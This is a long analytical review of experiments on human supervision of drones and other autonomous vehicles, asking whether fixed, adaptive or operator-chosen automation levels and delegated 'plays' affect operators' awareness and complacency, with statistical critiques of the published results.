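Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well operators tell bad routes from good ones (sensitivity) and how readily they reject a route (response bias). Counting only the bad routes caught would give a perfect score to an operator who rejected every route.

Take an invented experiment in which two operators each review 110 routes, of which 10 are bad and 100 are good. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of bad routes the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of good routes the operator rejects. The function z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then

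d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means more reluctance to reject, and zero means no leaning either way.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad routes rejected | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good routes rejected | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −0.842 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Response bias, c | 0.70 | 0.00 |

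B catches more errors than A because B is more suspicious, not because B is better at telling good routes from bad ones. If A were suspicious enough to reject 20 good routes, as B does, and kept the same d′ of 1.90, A would catch about 85 per cent of the bad routes, slightly more than B does now.

B may still be the better operator, since B's suspicion is worthwhile if a needless rejection wastes only a minute while accepting a bad route loses a drone. But if B had chosen the automation level and A had not, the result would be poor evidence that choosing had improved B's awareness.

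These figures also don't establish that A is better than B at telling good routes from bad. If A had caught five bad routes instead of six, A's d′ would have been 1.64, just below B's. Ten failures per person are too few to measure sensitivity precisely, and one is too few to calculate a useful value for an individual. The need for many failures conflicts with the need to study first failures. One way to meet both needs is to run a long reliable period that ends in a single failure, then a session with many more, and to analyse the first failure separately.

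The choice of formula also affects the results. Durlach and Chen could not use a false-alarm rate, because there is no natural way to count the times when nothing on a map changed. They subtracted false alarms from correct detections and divided the result by the number of real changes plus false alarms. Their formula would give route-checker A a score of 0.07 and B a score of −0.40. The gap is so wide because the formula gives each wrongly rejected good route the same weight as each bad route caught, although there were ten times as many good routes as bad ones.

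### What a test of delegation needs to record

To find out whether choosing the automation keeps supervisors aware and prevents complacency, an experiment should record at least:

- every change of automation level, when it happened and who made it
- what each group could see on its displays, and what other tasks it had at the time
- answers about perception, comprehension and projection, scored separately, including what each vehicle's current setting will make it do
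- how often operators checked the automated vehicles before anything failed, and how much checking the task called for
- the response to the first failure, separately from later ones
- good actions that operators wrongly rejected, as well as bad ones they caught
- whether each error came from trusting a silent aid or from following wrong advice

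## What does fixed automation do to a vehicle supervisor's awareness?

Advocates of delegation want to improve on fixed automation, so it matters how aware supervisors are when they did not choose the level of automation. Results from experiments with uncrewed vehicles are mixed. A fixed aid can make people considerably more aware of what is happening around their vehicles than they are when working manually, because it takes over tasks that kept them busy. The best-known experiment did not test whether they also notice when the aid itself goes wrong.

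### A reconnaissance mission with and without an aid

In the main experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 16 young adults each supervised a drone and a ground robot through twelve five-minute simulated missions, four with no aid, four with fixed automation and four with adaptive automation.

The missions were busy. The drone passed over 20 possible targets, and participants had six seconds to zoom in on and identify each one. The ground robot stopped seven times and waited for an instruction to continue or take another route. Twenty radio call signs came in, and participants had to acknowledge their own within five seconds. Eight times, an icon on the map jumped two grid squares, and participants had to press the space bar if they noticed.

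The aid, which took over the identification of targets, came on halfway through every mission under fixed automation. Under adaptive automation it came on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. The three conditions did not differ in awareness before that point. Afterwards they did:

| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
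| Icon moves noticed after halfway | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly after halfway | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge a call sign after halfway | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People scored clearly higher on both measures of awareness with fixed automation than with manual work. They did better still at noticing icon moves with adaptive automation, but its advantage over fixed automation on the questions was not statistically significant. An earlier overview by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo of what appears to be the same experiment reported that adaptive automation improved answers too, but the full results do not support this. The comparison was weak because each person answered only eight questions per condition after the halfway point.

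Parasuraman and colleagues report that change detection rose from 42.9 per cent under fixed automation to 57.8 per cent under adaptive automation, a gain of 15 percentage points, or about 35 per cent. They give the relative gain as 34 per cent in one place and 54 per cent in another, and the higher figure overstates the benefit of adaptive automation by about half. They also report that the two automated conditions improved detection by 112 per cent over manual work, but their averages give about 123 per cent. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the results.

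### How much did awareness really rise?

The score of 29.7 per cent for manual work is well below what guessing should achieve on yes-or-no questions. The most likely explanation is that overloaded participants left many questions unanswered and the experimenters counted those as wrong. In a preliminary experiment with the same simulation, 16 people without any aid averaged 2.67 correct answers out of 4, or 67 per cent, about the same as people with the adaptive aid in the main experiment. So part of the apparent rise in awareness may have occurred only because the aid gave people time to reply.

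The evidence from icon moves is better, since noticing a move takes more than free time. However, Parasuraman and colleagues do not report how often participants gave false alarms, and participants with less to do might have pressed the space bar more readily on a suspicion. Still, detection nearly doubled with the fixed aid, and more guessing seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The gap between fixed and adaptive automation is much harder to interpret. Nearly all participants fell below the threshold at the halfway point, so the adaptive aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. In those 60, participants got the same aid at the same moment and for the same length of time as under fixed automation. Excluding the participants who performed well enough to keep the aid off did not change the results.

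If the two conditions were almost identical in practice, the adaptive rule is very unlikely to have worked by providing help at a better time. Participants may have worked differently because they knew the aid depended on their performance, or the difference may have arisen by chance. Either way, the experiment is weaker evidence for well-timed changes in automation level than its authors suggest, and stronger evidence that some kind of aid helps.

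The study by Parasuraman and colleagues offers no evidence about complacency, because a participant who stopped checking the aid would have scored no worse. The researchers instructed participants to monitor what the aid identified, but they don't report how reliable it was or describe any mistakes it made.

### Where the freed attention goes

The preliminary experiment helps explain why a fixed aid helps people notice things. When nothing flashed on the screen to distract them, participants noticed 42.2 per cent of icon moves in missions with 10 targets to identify, but only 28.1 per cent in missions with 20. Reducing their work therefore improved their awareness of the map even without automation. When the ground robot's status bar flashed at the same time as the move, participants noticed about 13 per cent of moves, regardless of the number of targets.

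An aid frees attention by letting people skip a task, but that task is also how they would have found the aid's errors. In the reconnaissance mission, people who no longer zoomed in on each target had more time for the map but fewer chances to see whether the aid had mistaken a harmless object for an enemy.

The same trade-off would arise with the three drones bound for the bridges. When an automated planner draws the routes, the operator has time to watch the map and sees at once that the missile launcher has moved, but may miss a route that still relies on the launcher's old position. An experimenter who asked operators about the launcher would conclude that automation had raised their awareness, but might well conclude the opposite after counting the bad routes they caught, as the lumberjack hypothesis predicts.

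How much attention an aid frees depends on which task it takes over. Taylor and colleagues had 60 students drive a simulated ground robot through a town while watching a video feed for armed people and reporting icon changes on a map. For 29 of the students, an aid could do the driving. Following the route was a manual task that took little effort, while the other two tasks competed for visual attention. Handing over the driving raised the share of icon changes the students identified only from 44.4 to 47.8 per cent.

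The other 31 students had an aid that made a sound whenever an icon changed. They identified 64.0 per cent of changes with the sound and 43.6 per cent without it. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well they were monitoring the map by themselves, because the sound alerted them when to look.

Taylor and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive versions of both aids. The fixed version stayed on for the whole 24 minutes. The adaptive version followed changes in the difficulty of the map task after a three-minute delay, and was on for half the time. Students did better on the map task with fixed automation than with adaptive, by 59.7 to 50.3 per cent with the sound and by 43.3 to 40.8 per cent with automated driving. On the video feed, they spotted 71.3 per cent of threats with fixed automation and 75.3 per cent with adaptive. Because the fixed aid was on for twice as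 long, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the level of automation. But it does show that one arrangement can be better for awareness of one part of the situation and worse for another, a difference that would not appear in a single awareness score.

Automated driving also seemed to leave people less involved. Worry usually declines as people settle into a task, and it did among the students with the sound, but it stayed at its starting level among those with automated driving. Taylor and colleagues took this, together with heart-rate data, as evidence that the students with automated driving had disengaged and were merely keeping watch. The interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, and the experiment did not test it by having the automation fail.

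### The display matters too

Part of the apparent effect of fixed automation may come from how the display presents the vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles for hazards. They rated their awareness higher with tactile cues, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual cues alone, and their workload did not rise. These ratings, made on the SART scale, show only how aware people felt, but they improved without any change in the vehicles' level of automation.

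Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force Research Laboratory experiment that tested three ways of switching an operator's view from one drone's camera to another's. In the first, the picture cut directly to the new camera. In the second, the view automatically rose to a synthetic view from about 12,000 feet above the other drone, stayed there for two seconds and then descended into the new picture. In the third, the operator could look around from that height and decide when to descend.

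The transitions delayed the new picture by several seconds, yet people made better decisions afterwards about where to point the camera. Results were better when operators controlled the overhead view, but that control also let them look for longer. Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that a longer pause in the automatic version might work just as well.

### Better scores and worse mistakes

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared four fixed levels of decision support. Each operator managed four drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. At the highest level, the software acted unless the operator objected. Performance was best on several measures at this level, but drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

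This pattern worries critics of high fixed automation, and it appeared within a single mission where average performance was good. Performance did not rise or fall steadily with the level of automation, though. It was worst at a level that left more to the operator, where the software predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. The graphical forecast led people to rearrange the whole schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and they became overwhelmed.

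Mitchell and colleagues also classified the time drones spent waiting for attention by cause. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator had not realised that a drone needed anything, so faster commands would not have reduced it. The researchers concluded that the need to keep track of events will limit how many vehicles one person can supervise, whatever the software does.

The Air Force laboratory's experiments on routing come closer to testing complacency. They used a simulator called ALOA, which let the experimenters set the level of automation separately for several tasks. In the first experiment, participants routed either one drone or three at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time checking an aid that was not always right. So a high level of automation does not in itself stop people from checking, although checking can use up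 the time the automation was meant to save.

In later experiments, when a request for new images came in, participants first allocated the work among the drones and then rerouted them. Each task had a low level of automation, which required more manual selections, and a high level, which automated many of the steps. The experimenters also varied how often the router was right. According to Ruff and Calhoun, participants at the high level appeared to become complacent and, for instance, missed a router error after a run of reliable trials. An unreliable router hurt performance less at the low level.

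The missed error is the kind of first failure that matters most for the delegation claim, but the laboratory's summary gives no sample size, reliability or effect size for the experiment, and does not report how often people checked the routes. The task may also have encouraged shallow checking, since participants only had to confirm the routing parameters. In a follow-up, the experimenters required people to inspect the route on the map. They again found that the level of automation on one task could affect performance on others, but the summary does not report whether closer inspection prevented the missed errors.

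Failures of this kind have occurred in more than one simulator. Crystal Miller's 2013 thesis, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, which used ALOA, cites research by Muthard and Wickens in which operators detected only 30 per cent of the automation errors experimenters introduced.

### Two hours with the same aid

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) reports much fuller figures from a later experiment on the same simulator. In it, 131 students supervised four drones for two hours, with little to do for much of that time. The software routed the drones without error. An aid recommended an answer for each image the drones sent back, and the participant had to confirm or change it before time ran out. In the easier task, participants counted green diamonds laid over a picture. In the harder one, they decided whether the aid had correctly marked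 enemy tanks, which looked very similar to friendly ones, and authorised or withheld a strike.

One group's aid was right 86.7 per cent of the time and the other's 60 per cent. People with the better aid were more accurate, but both groups became much less engaged over the two hours, by 1.31 standard deviations on a questionnaire. Accuracy on the tank task also fell in the second hour, especially with the poorer aid. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below its level in the first 15 minutes. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, possibly because people could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes.

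At the start of the tank task, people agreed with the aid more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end they agreed less often than it justified. Wohleber et al. had expected tired people to agree more often, to save effort. Judging the aid's advice may itself be a task that people drop when they are tired, even though they would do better to use the advice. If so, supervisors who lose interest under fixed automation may ignore the aid instead of relying on it.

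This makes it risky to treat disengagement as a sign of complacency, but the experiment does not rule complacency out. Even the better aid made about eight mistakes in each 60-image task, and nobody experienced the long run of faultless advice after which a first failure reveals most about complacency. The experiment measured dependence by how often people confirmed the recommendation, whether they had checked it carefully or not at all, and the analysis did not separate agreement with good advice from agreement with bad advice.

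### When two tasks have different levels

The Air Force experiments on allocation and routing suggest that fixed automation can cause mode confusion, even though the operator has only one arrangement to learn. Participants finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The first version produced little workload, so the laboratory repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Performance was again better with similar levels, this time across several of the mission's tasks.

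Ruff and Calhoun take this as evidence of mode errors. An operator who has just watched the software assign three new photographs to three drones may expect it to draw the routes as well, and lose time before realising it is waiting for instructions.

But the evidence consists of slower or poorer performance, which mixed levels could also cause in another way. Switching from a task that needs only a confirmation to one that needs a series of manual choices may take time even for a participant who knows which setting is in force. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by asking participants what the router was about to do, or by looking for commands that made sense only under the other setting.

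If mode errors are the right explanation, they complicate the case for flexible automation, because an operator who adjusts each task separately will often produce the mixed levels that caused trouble here. Operators might remember the mixture more easily if they chose it themselves, but these experiments didn't test that because the experimenters set the levels. Ruff and Calhoun warn that lowering the automation on one task to counter complacency could do more harm than good if it leaves the operator confused about the rest.

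## Do supervisors notice more when they set the automation level themselves?

The Air Force laboratory whose participants seemed to grow complacent under high fixed automation also let people set the level themselves. They noticed slightly more changes on the map when they did this than under adaptive automation. We can't tell from this whether choosing the level is better than working at a fixed one.

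### An experiment on choosing

Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) reported the experiment in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. Participants supervised several drones in the ALOA simulator, and the level of automation varied on only one task, the analysis of images that the drones sent back. Crystal Miller, whose thesis used a slightly later version of the simulator, describes this task in detail. Participants had 20 seconds to count the green diamonds among other shapes laid over a picture, and the aid gave more help at higher levels:

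| Level | What the aid shows | What the participant does | Correct answers in Miller's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Eight possible counts | Picks one | 62% |
| Medium | The same eight, with one recommended | Picks one | 72% |
| High | One recommended count | Accepts or rejects it; if time runs out, the aid accepts it | 86% |

In Miller's version, the aid recommended the right count for 24 of the 30 images in each 15-minute mission. Besides the allocation and rerouting tasks, participants clicked on warning lights when they turned yellow and answered questions by text message. For the change detection task, they watched for a red aircraft that appeared at a random place on the map and vanished after ten seconds unless they clicked on it.

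Everyone in the experiment by Kidwell and colleagues completed both adaptable and adaptive missions. In the adaptable missions, they could change the automation level of the image task at any time through a window on the screen. In the adaptive missions, the system changed the level in response to their performance.

In Ruff and Calhoun's summary of the results, which gives no scores, people on average detected changes slightly better when they set the automation level themselves, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Kidwell and colleagues also found that choosing the level increased workload and made participants more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may itself keep operators involved and alert to unexpected events, and that the longer image times reflect the work of managing the level.

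That interpretation is reasonable, but a shift of attention from the images to the map would produce the same pattern. People who look at the map a little more and at the images a little less will catch more red aircraft and take longer to count diamonds, without being any more alert overall. The screen layout might encourage this shift. In Miller's version, the panel that displays the current automation level is right beside the map. If Kidwell's participants changed the level there, each change would have brought their eyes close to where the red aircraft appeared.

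The two arrangements probably also differed in how much automation people used. The adaptive system set the automation level based on performance, whereas the level participants chose depended strongly on their personality.

### What the change detection score can show

The sudden appearance of an icon is about the easiest change to see on a map, and Durlach and Chen's students never missed it on their much less busy display. Miller's participants clicked on 87 per cent of the red aircraft, taking less than four seconds on average when they did. Scores that high leave little room for a better arrangement to improve them, so a slight gain could hide a larger difference in alertness. But participants knew that red aircraft would appear and that they had to click on them, so a good score is evidence of perception only.

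The score also does not show whether they caught the aid's mistakes. Accuracy on the image task is not a reliable measure of this either, because the task changes with the automation level. At the high level, someone offered a count of one can reject it after finding two diamonds, but at the medium level they have to find the exact number. This is probably one reason Miller's participants did better than the aid at the high level (86 per cent against 80) and worse at the medium level. An operator who prefers lower levels would therefore tend to get a lower accuracy score even if they checked the aid just as carefully.

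### Adaptive automation against a fixed level

The same laboratory compared adaptive with fixed automation in two other experiments, published in 2011 and 2012. In both, the automation level of the image task either changed with the participant's performance on five types of task or stayed the same throughout.

The adaptive rule changed the automation level according to the participant's speed. The system timed each completed task and compared the time with an expected range, which for an image was 10 to 13 seconds in Miller's version. A slow task added one point to a running score, a fast task took one off, and a task within the range left the score unchanged. In Miller's version, the score started at 2, the level went up when the score reached 5 and down when it reached 0, and the score returned to 2 after each change.

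In the 2011 experiment, people did better on the image task and other tasks with adaptive automation. They also preferred it and felt that it reduced their workload. But the automation level went up more often than it came down. Ruff and Calhoun explain that the aid already helped people perform well at a high level, so they found it hard to meet the requirement for lowering it. The laboratory intended the rule to keep people involved whenever they could cope, but it tended to leave them at the levels where complacency is most likely.

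The drift also makes the advantage of adaptive automation harder to interpret. If the fixed level was low or medium, supervisors got more help with the images in the adaptive missions, and Miller's figures suggest that more help means more correct answers. Ruff and Calhoun do not say which fixed level the laboratory used.

For the 2012 experiment, the laboratory made the automation level easier to lower but kept the same requirement for raising it. In the version Miller describes, three slow tasks raised the level but only two fast ones lowered it. As intended, people spent more time at lower levels, and Miller's participants spent 64 per cent of their time at the lowest. Adaptive automation still produced faster and more accurate image analysis than the fixed level did. Extra help from the automation is therefore a less likely explanation for the gain, though it could still account for some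 of it if the fixed level was the lowest one.

The adaptive rule had another weakness that affects the comparison with operator choice. One participant in the 2012 experiment reported dealing quickly with the warning lights because they were easier than the images. Many others admitted neglecting the images, the most important task, in favour of simpler ones. Fast responses to the easy tasks kept the automation level low while performance on the images suffered. Anyone who worked out the rule could have used it to influence the level. Adaptive automation may therefore already give people some control, in which case a comparison with adaptable automation would underestimate the effect of choosing the level.

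### Why the results do not add up

If adaptable automation beats adaptive automation, and adaptive automation beats a fixed level, it is tempting to conclude that adaptable automation beats a fixed level. Some invented figures show what is wrong with this:

| | Fixed | Adaptive | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes noticed in experiment 1 | 75% | 80% | not tested |
| Changes noticed in experiment 2 | not tested | 87% | 90% |

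We can add the two gains (5 points and 3 points) and conclude that adaptable automation is 8 points better than a fixed level only if the fixed level would also have scored 5 points less than adaptive automation in experiment 2. If experiment 2 had a lighter workload, so that people could manage well without changes of level and a change only distracted them, a fixed level might have scored 91 per cent, which is better than either adaptive or adaptable automation.

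The laboratory's experiments used different rules for adaptive automation in 2011 and 2012. Their workload also differed, with the red aircraft appearing 4 times per mission in the earlier experiments and 17 times in Miller's.

The measures don't match either. Adaptive automation's most consistent advantage over fixed automation was on the image task, where people were slower with adaptable automation than with adaptive. If both adaptable and fixed automation are slower than adaptive, we can't tell which of the two is faster. For change detection, the argument has to rely on the 2011 experiment. Adaptive automation also improved performance on other tasks in that experiment, but the rule used to adapt it drifted towards high levels.

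The benefit of choosing also depends heavily on which fixed level the experimenter compares it with. Johnson (2025) cites laboratory work in which both adaptive automation and an intermediate level supported awareness better than fully manual or fully automatic work. Choosing might therefore look beneficial compared with either extreme but useless compared with a sensible intermediate level. Gloria Calhoun, who took part in nearly all of the Air Force experiments, has since favoured operator choice, calling it the forefront of human-automation teaming in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022). As the title suggests, though, she is comparing it with adaptive automation, and a designer who could pick a good fixed level instead needs a comparison with that level.

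In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), participants had to detect targets by sight and by sound. Some could choose among four levels of automation, while others had to work at a level set by the experimenters, and the second group performed better. Among those who could choose, people who were worse at controlling their attention tended to choose more automation. The experiment did not involve supervising vehicles, so its results may not hold for drones, but they are a reason not to assume that people pick the level that suits them best.

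### Is it enough for the level to change?

The laboratory recognised that adaptive automation might have outperformed the fixed level simply because the level changed. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, with 24 participants in two groups. In one group, the image task's automation level followed each person's performance, under the corrected rule. In the other, it changed at preset times, about as often as it had in an earlier adaptive experiment.

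Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a real effect of the timing of the changes. With 12 people in each group, the chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation is only about one in five. Even if both groups had had the same average score, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 0.85 standard deviations in either direction, which is compatible with a large advantage for either arrangement.

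To show that two arrangements are practically equal, researchers have to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then test enough people to rule out anything larger. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, they would need nearly 90 people in each group, even if the averages came out identical.

The experiment was also limited as a test of mere change because the level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the groups differed in the number of changes as well as their timing. Without a fixed-level group, the experiment couldn't show whether the two kinds of change were equally helpful or neither was better than leaving the level alone. Nobody in either group chose the level, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of choice.

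Miller's thesis offers some further evidence, although it too had no fixed or self-chosen level. It tested two adaptive rules on 32 participants. One rule treated all tasks alike, and the other gave more weight to important tasks such as spotting the red aircraft. The automation level changed an average of 7.8 times per mission under the weighted rule and 4.2 times under the unweighted one. Despite having nearly twice as many changes, the weighted group caught 87.5 per cent of the red aircraft, compared with 85.7 per cent for the other group, a difference well within chance. The samples were again small, but the result does not support the idea that change alone keeps people alert.

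The people who experienced more changes reported being surprised by the automation less often. Miller takes this as a sign that the weighted rule suited them better. The result suggests that frequent changes don't have to confuse operators if the changes make sense to them. Operators who make the changes themselves should find them even less confusing.

### Giving one person another's changes

Ruff and colleagues recommended following up their experiment with a yoked design, which imposes one operator's sequence of level changes on another. If the first operator chooses to raise the level of the image aid in minute 3 and lower it in minute 7, the partner's aid changes in the same way at the same times.

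Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used this design in two NASA-funded experiments, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students performed a set of flight-like tasks, with no drones to supervise. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target (the tracking task) and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also monitored four gauges. An automated system normally corrected abnormal readings and lit a red warning light, but it sometimes failed, and the student then had ten seconds to notice and press a key. After each of three 15-minute sessions, the screen went blank and the students had to recall the readings of five other displays.

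In the experiment on choice, half of the students could press a button to have the computer take over the tracking task for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the others was yoked to one of them. After excluding four people who could not do the tasks adequately, Bailey and colleagues analysed the results of 36:

| Measure | Students who chose | Yoked students | Statistically significant? |
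|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of the gauge automation noticed | 88.8% | 81.7% | No |
| Display readings recalled | 64.4% | 71.1% | No |
| Tracking error | 33.6 | 27.2 | No |
| Fuel management error | 182.8 | 127.7 | Yes |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 73.5 | 60.5 | Yes |

Students who chose their automation level noticed somewhat more failures but recalled somewhat fewer readings, and either difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with 18 people per group, gives wide 95 per cent intervals for the effect of choice. They run from 5 percentage points worse to 19 points better for failures noticed, and from 24 points worse to 11 points better for recall.

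The drawbacks are much clearer. Students who had to decide when to use the automation found the work harder and managed the fuel less well. Bailey and colleagues argue that these students had in effect taken on an extra task, since they had to monitor their own performance to judge when they needed help. Kidwell and colleagues also found a higher workload, but in Bailey's study it can't be due to a difference in the amount of automation.

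Bailey and colleagues also report that people who used the button more had worse tracking scores and higher workload. They conclude that using it distracted people from the tracking task. It is at least as likely that people who were struggling asked for help more often. The analysis appears to count each student three times, once per session, even though the students rated their workload only once, so the relationship is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

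### What the brain signals add

The weakness of a yoked comparison is that the changes may come at bad times for the partner. The other experiment by Bailey and colleagues shows how much this might matter. None of the students in it could choose when the automation changed. For half of them, a computer estimated engagement from electrical activity recorded from the scalp and used the estimate to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic control. The other half received the switches that someone else's brain signals had triggered.

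The students whose own signals controlled the switching recalled 68 per cent of the readings, compared with 61 per cent for their partners, and noticed 87 per cent of the failures, compared with 77 per cent. Neither difference was significant, nor were those in tracking, fuel management or workload. This suggests that well-timed changes are not a great help by themselves.

Before the experiment, the students filled in a questionnaire on attitudes to automation that scored their complacency potential. High scorers seemed to benefit from having their own switches. Among students with someone else's switches, high scorers recalled fewer readings than low scorers, but among students with their own, the two groups did about equally well. Timing may therefore matter more for people who are inclined to trust machines. If so, a yoked experiment on choice could attribute to choosing a benefit that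 comes from better timing. An experimenter could reduce this problem by having people repeat a mission with the same events and the level changes they had made the first time. The timing would still roughly suit them, although they would also have had some practice.

Bailey and colleagues also compared students who switched the automation themselves with students whose brain signals controlled the switching. This comparison is closer to what Kidwell and colleagues tested, though its two groups came from separate experiments. Workload was significantly higher for the students who chose (73.5 compared with 58.6), but awareness and the detection of failures did not differ significantly. The slight advantage in noticing things found in the drone simulator study did not appear here.

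### How far the button resembles delegation

The students' button was an awkward form of adaptable automation because each press gave them only ten seconds of automatic tracking, after which they had to decide again whether to press it. Most of them had automatic tracking for only about 7 per cent of the time, or about six presses in a 15-minute session. A drone operator who leaves a level set for several minutes has fewer decisions to make, so the added workload may be smaller.

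In both the NASA experiment and the one by Kidwell and colleagues, people controlled the automation of one task while the researchers measured how well they noticed something else. The students could automate the tracking, but the failures occurred in the gauge system, which they couldn't control. That system failed to correct either 10 or 35 per cent of abnormal readings, depending on the group. In the experiment on choice, students noticed 80 per cent of the failures when failures were rare and 91 per cent when they were common, which would be expected if people check a reliable system less.

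The argument for delegation mainly concerns the automation that the operator has just instructed, so a yoked experiment with drones would have to make that automation fail. One operator might choose how much of the route planning to hand over, while a partner received the same levels at the same times, with a few seconds' warning of each change to limit the surprise. After a long run of good routes, the planner would give both operators the same bad route.

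## What happens when a delegated play does not fit the situation?

Suppose the operator of the three drones calls "avoid and continue" to get them past the missile launcher. The play calculates the detour only once, when called, so it relies on the launcher staying where it is. But this launcher is on a truck, which starts driving towards the detour. The drones follow their new routes as planned, and no warning appears because nothing has broken. The operator has to notice that the play no longer suits the situation, cancel it and route the drones by hand.

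A play that does not fit the situation is a hard test for delegation because the operator sees no departure from the plan and must rely on their own understanding of what the play is for. Operators should notice the problem fairly quickly if calling a play makes them think about what it assumes, but more slowly if it mostly frees them to think about something else.

A misfit also differs from the failures in most of the experiments described so far, in which an aid gave wrong advice or a system stopped working. Researchers still disagree about what "automation failure" means. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of failure mechanisms in 2024 to help researchers design experiments, and it prompted fifteen commentaries. An operator can guard against an unreliable planner by trusting it less, but that helps little with a misfit, because the planner worked correctly and the error was in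 the choice of play.

### No play, or the wrong one

Christopher Miller's group studied such situations for the US Army and called them "non-optimal play environments". The term covers two basic cases: either no play exists for what the operator needs, or the only available plays fit poorly. A poor fit can exist from the start or develop while the play is running, so an experimenter has three situations to choose from:

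| Situation | Example with the three drones | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No play exists | A drone must follow a moving boat, but every play is for fixed places | Searching the menu instead of taking manual control |
| The play fits poorly from the start | The bridge is under low cloud, but the photography play always circles above it | Calling the play anyway because it is there |
| The play stops fitting | The launcher drives towards the detour | Leaving the play running |

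To test whether operators keep watching after they delegate, a play must fit at first and then stop fitting. An operator notices at once when no play on the menu is suitable. A play that fits poorly from the start tests the operator's judgement in choosing a play, when they are already looking at the situation.

Miller's group had four worries about people who get used to plays: complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias. In the drone example, a complacent operator would not recheck the routes. An operator misled by expectation might look at them but see the safe detour they expected. One who had lost the training would see the danger but fumble the manual routing, and one with automation bias would call another ready-made play when a hand-drawn route was better. All four problems would delay the operator's response to the launcher. But an operator who is out of practice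 may already be aware of the danger, and needs more time at the controls rather than a better way of staying alert.

By 2011 the group had explored some of these conditions in three experiments. NASA and US Air Force researchers later cited the work as evidence that plays improve mission performance and workload compared with manual control or with automation that handles one drone at a time. Those benefits don't resolve the four worries, because a mission can score well even when a bad play is left running for too long.

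### An event that the plays could not handle

Shaw, Emfield and colleagues directly tested what happens when a play does not fit the situation in *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2010). Participants supervised three simulated drones in an experiment that compared three levels of delegation and two task loads. One unexpected event required manual control, and people responded to it fastest when they had the highest-level plays and could also revert to manual control.

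That result is encouraging for advocates of delegation. The lumberjack hypothesis suggests the opposite order, in which people who delegated the most cope worst when the automation can no longer help. Varying the task load was also sensible, since Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency predicts trouble mainly when other tasks compete for attention.

Part of the result, however, is close to true by definition. If an event requires manual control, people who can't take it will deal with the event badly no matter how soon they notice it. The more informative finding is that access to the highest-level plays did not slow people down, provided they could switch to another form of control.

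The experiment compared levels of delegation without testing the effect of having a choice, so the advantage may come from the lighter workload of high-level plays rather than from having a choice. A fixed high level of automation with a manual override might do just as well. Only a yoked comparison, in which some participants are given the plays that others chose, could separate the two explanations.

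### Noticing and responding

A response time also includes the time the operator takes to notice that something is wrong, work out that the play is the cause, decide to abandon it and give new commands. Plays could lengthen the time to notice a problem and still shorten the total.

Suppose two operators have drones heading for the moving launcher. The operator who called a play notices after 14 seconds and takes another 6 to gain control, because no other task is urgent. The operator who is routing every drone by hand notices after 8 seconds, but is halfway through another drone's route and takes 16 more. The first operator responds sooner, in 20 seconds rather than 24, despite noticing 6 seconds later. An experimenter who measured only response times would probably conclude that the play improved awareness.

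Response times are still useful, because people cannot respond deliberately to something they haven't noticed. If operators with plays take over within 20 seconds, they must have noticed the problem by then, which rules out the worst kind of complacency. Shaw and colleagues' result therefore counts against the fear that high-level plays leave people oblivious, but it is much weaker evidence that plays make them more alert.

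Separating the two stages is possible but awkward. An experimenter could ask participants to press a key as soon as anything looks wrong, but this would lead them to expect trouble. Using the software's log to find when an operator cancels the play might be a compromise. It requires no extra instructions, and the cancellation is a closer estimate of when the operator noticed the problem than the completion of the replacement route is.

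How the event appears also affects what is being tested. A radio message that orders the operator to follow a boat tests how quickly people can leave a play, because they don't have to notice the event themselves, whereas a truck that starts to move without an alert tests whether they were watching.

### One surprise after how much reliable use?

Onnasch and her colleagues link complacency to a long period in which the automation works properly before its first failure. In an experiment that lasts an hour or two, with one surprise per participant, the surprise may therefore come before much complacency has developed. A fast response on the first day is weak evidence of how quickly an operator would respond after calling "avoid and continue" every working day for a year.

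More surprises per participant would not help, because only the first catches people unprepared. The weakness is the short history before it.

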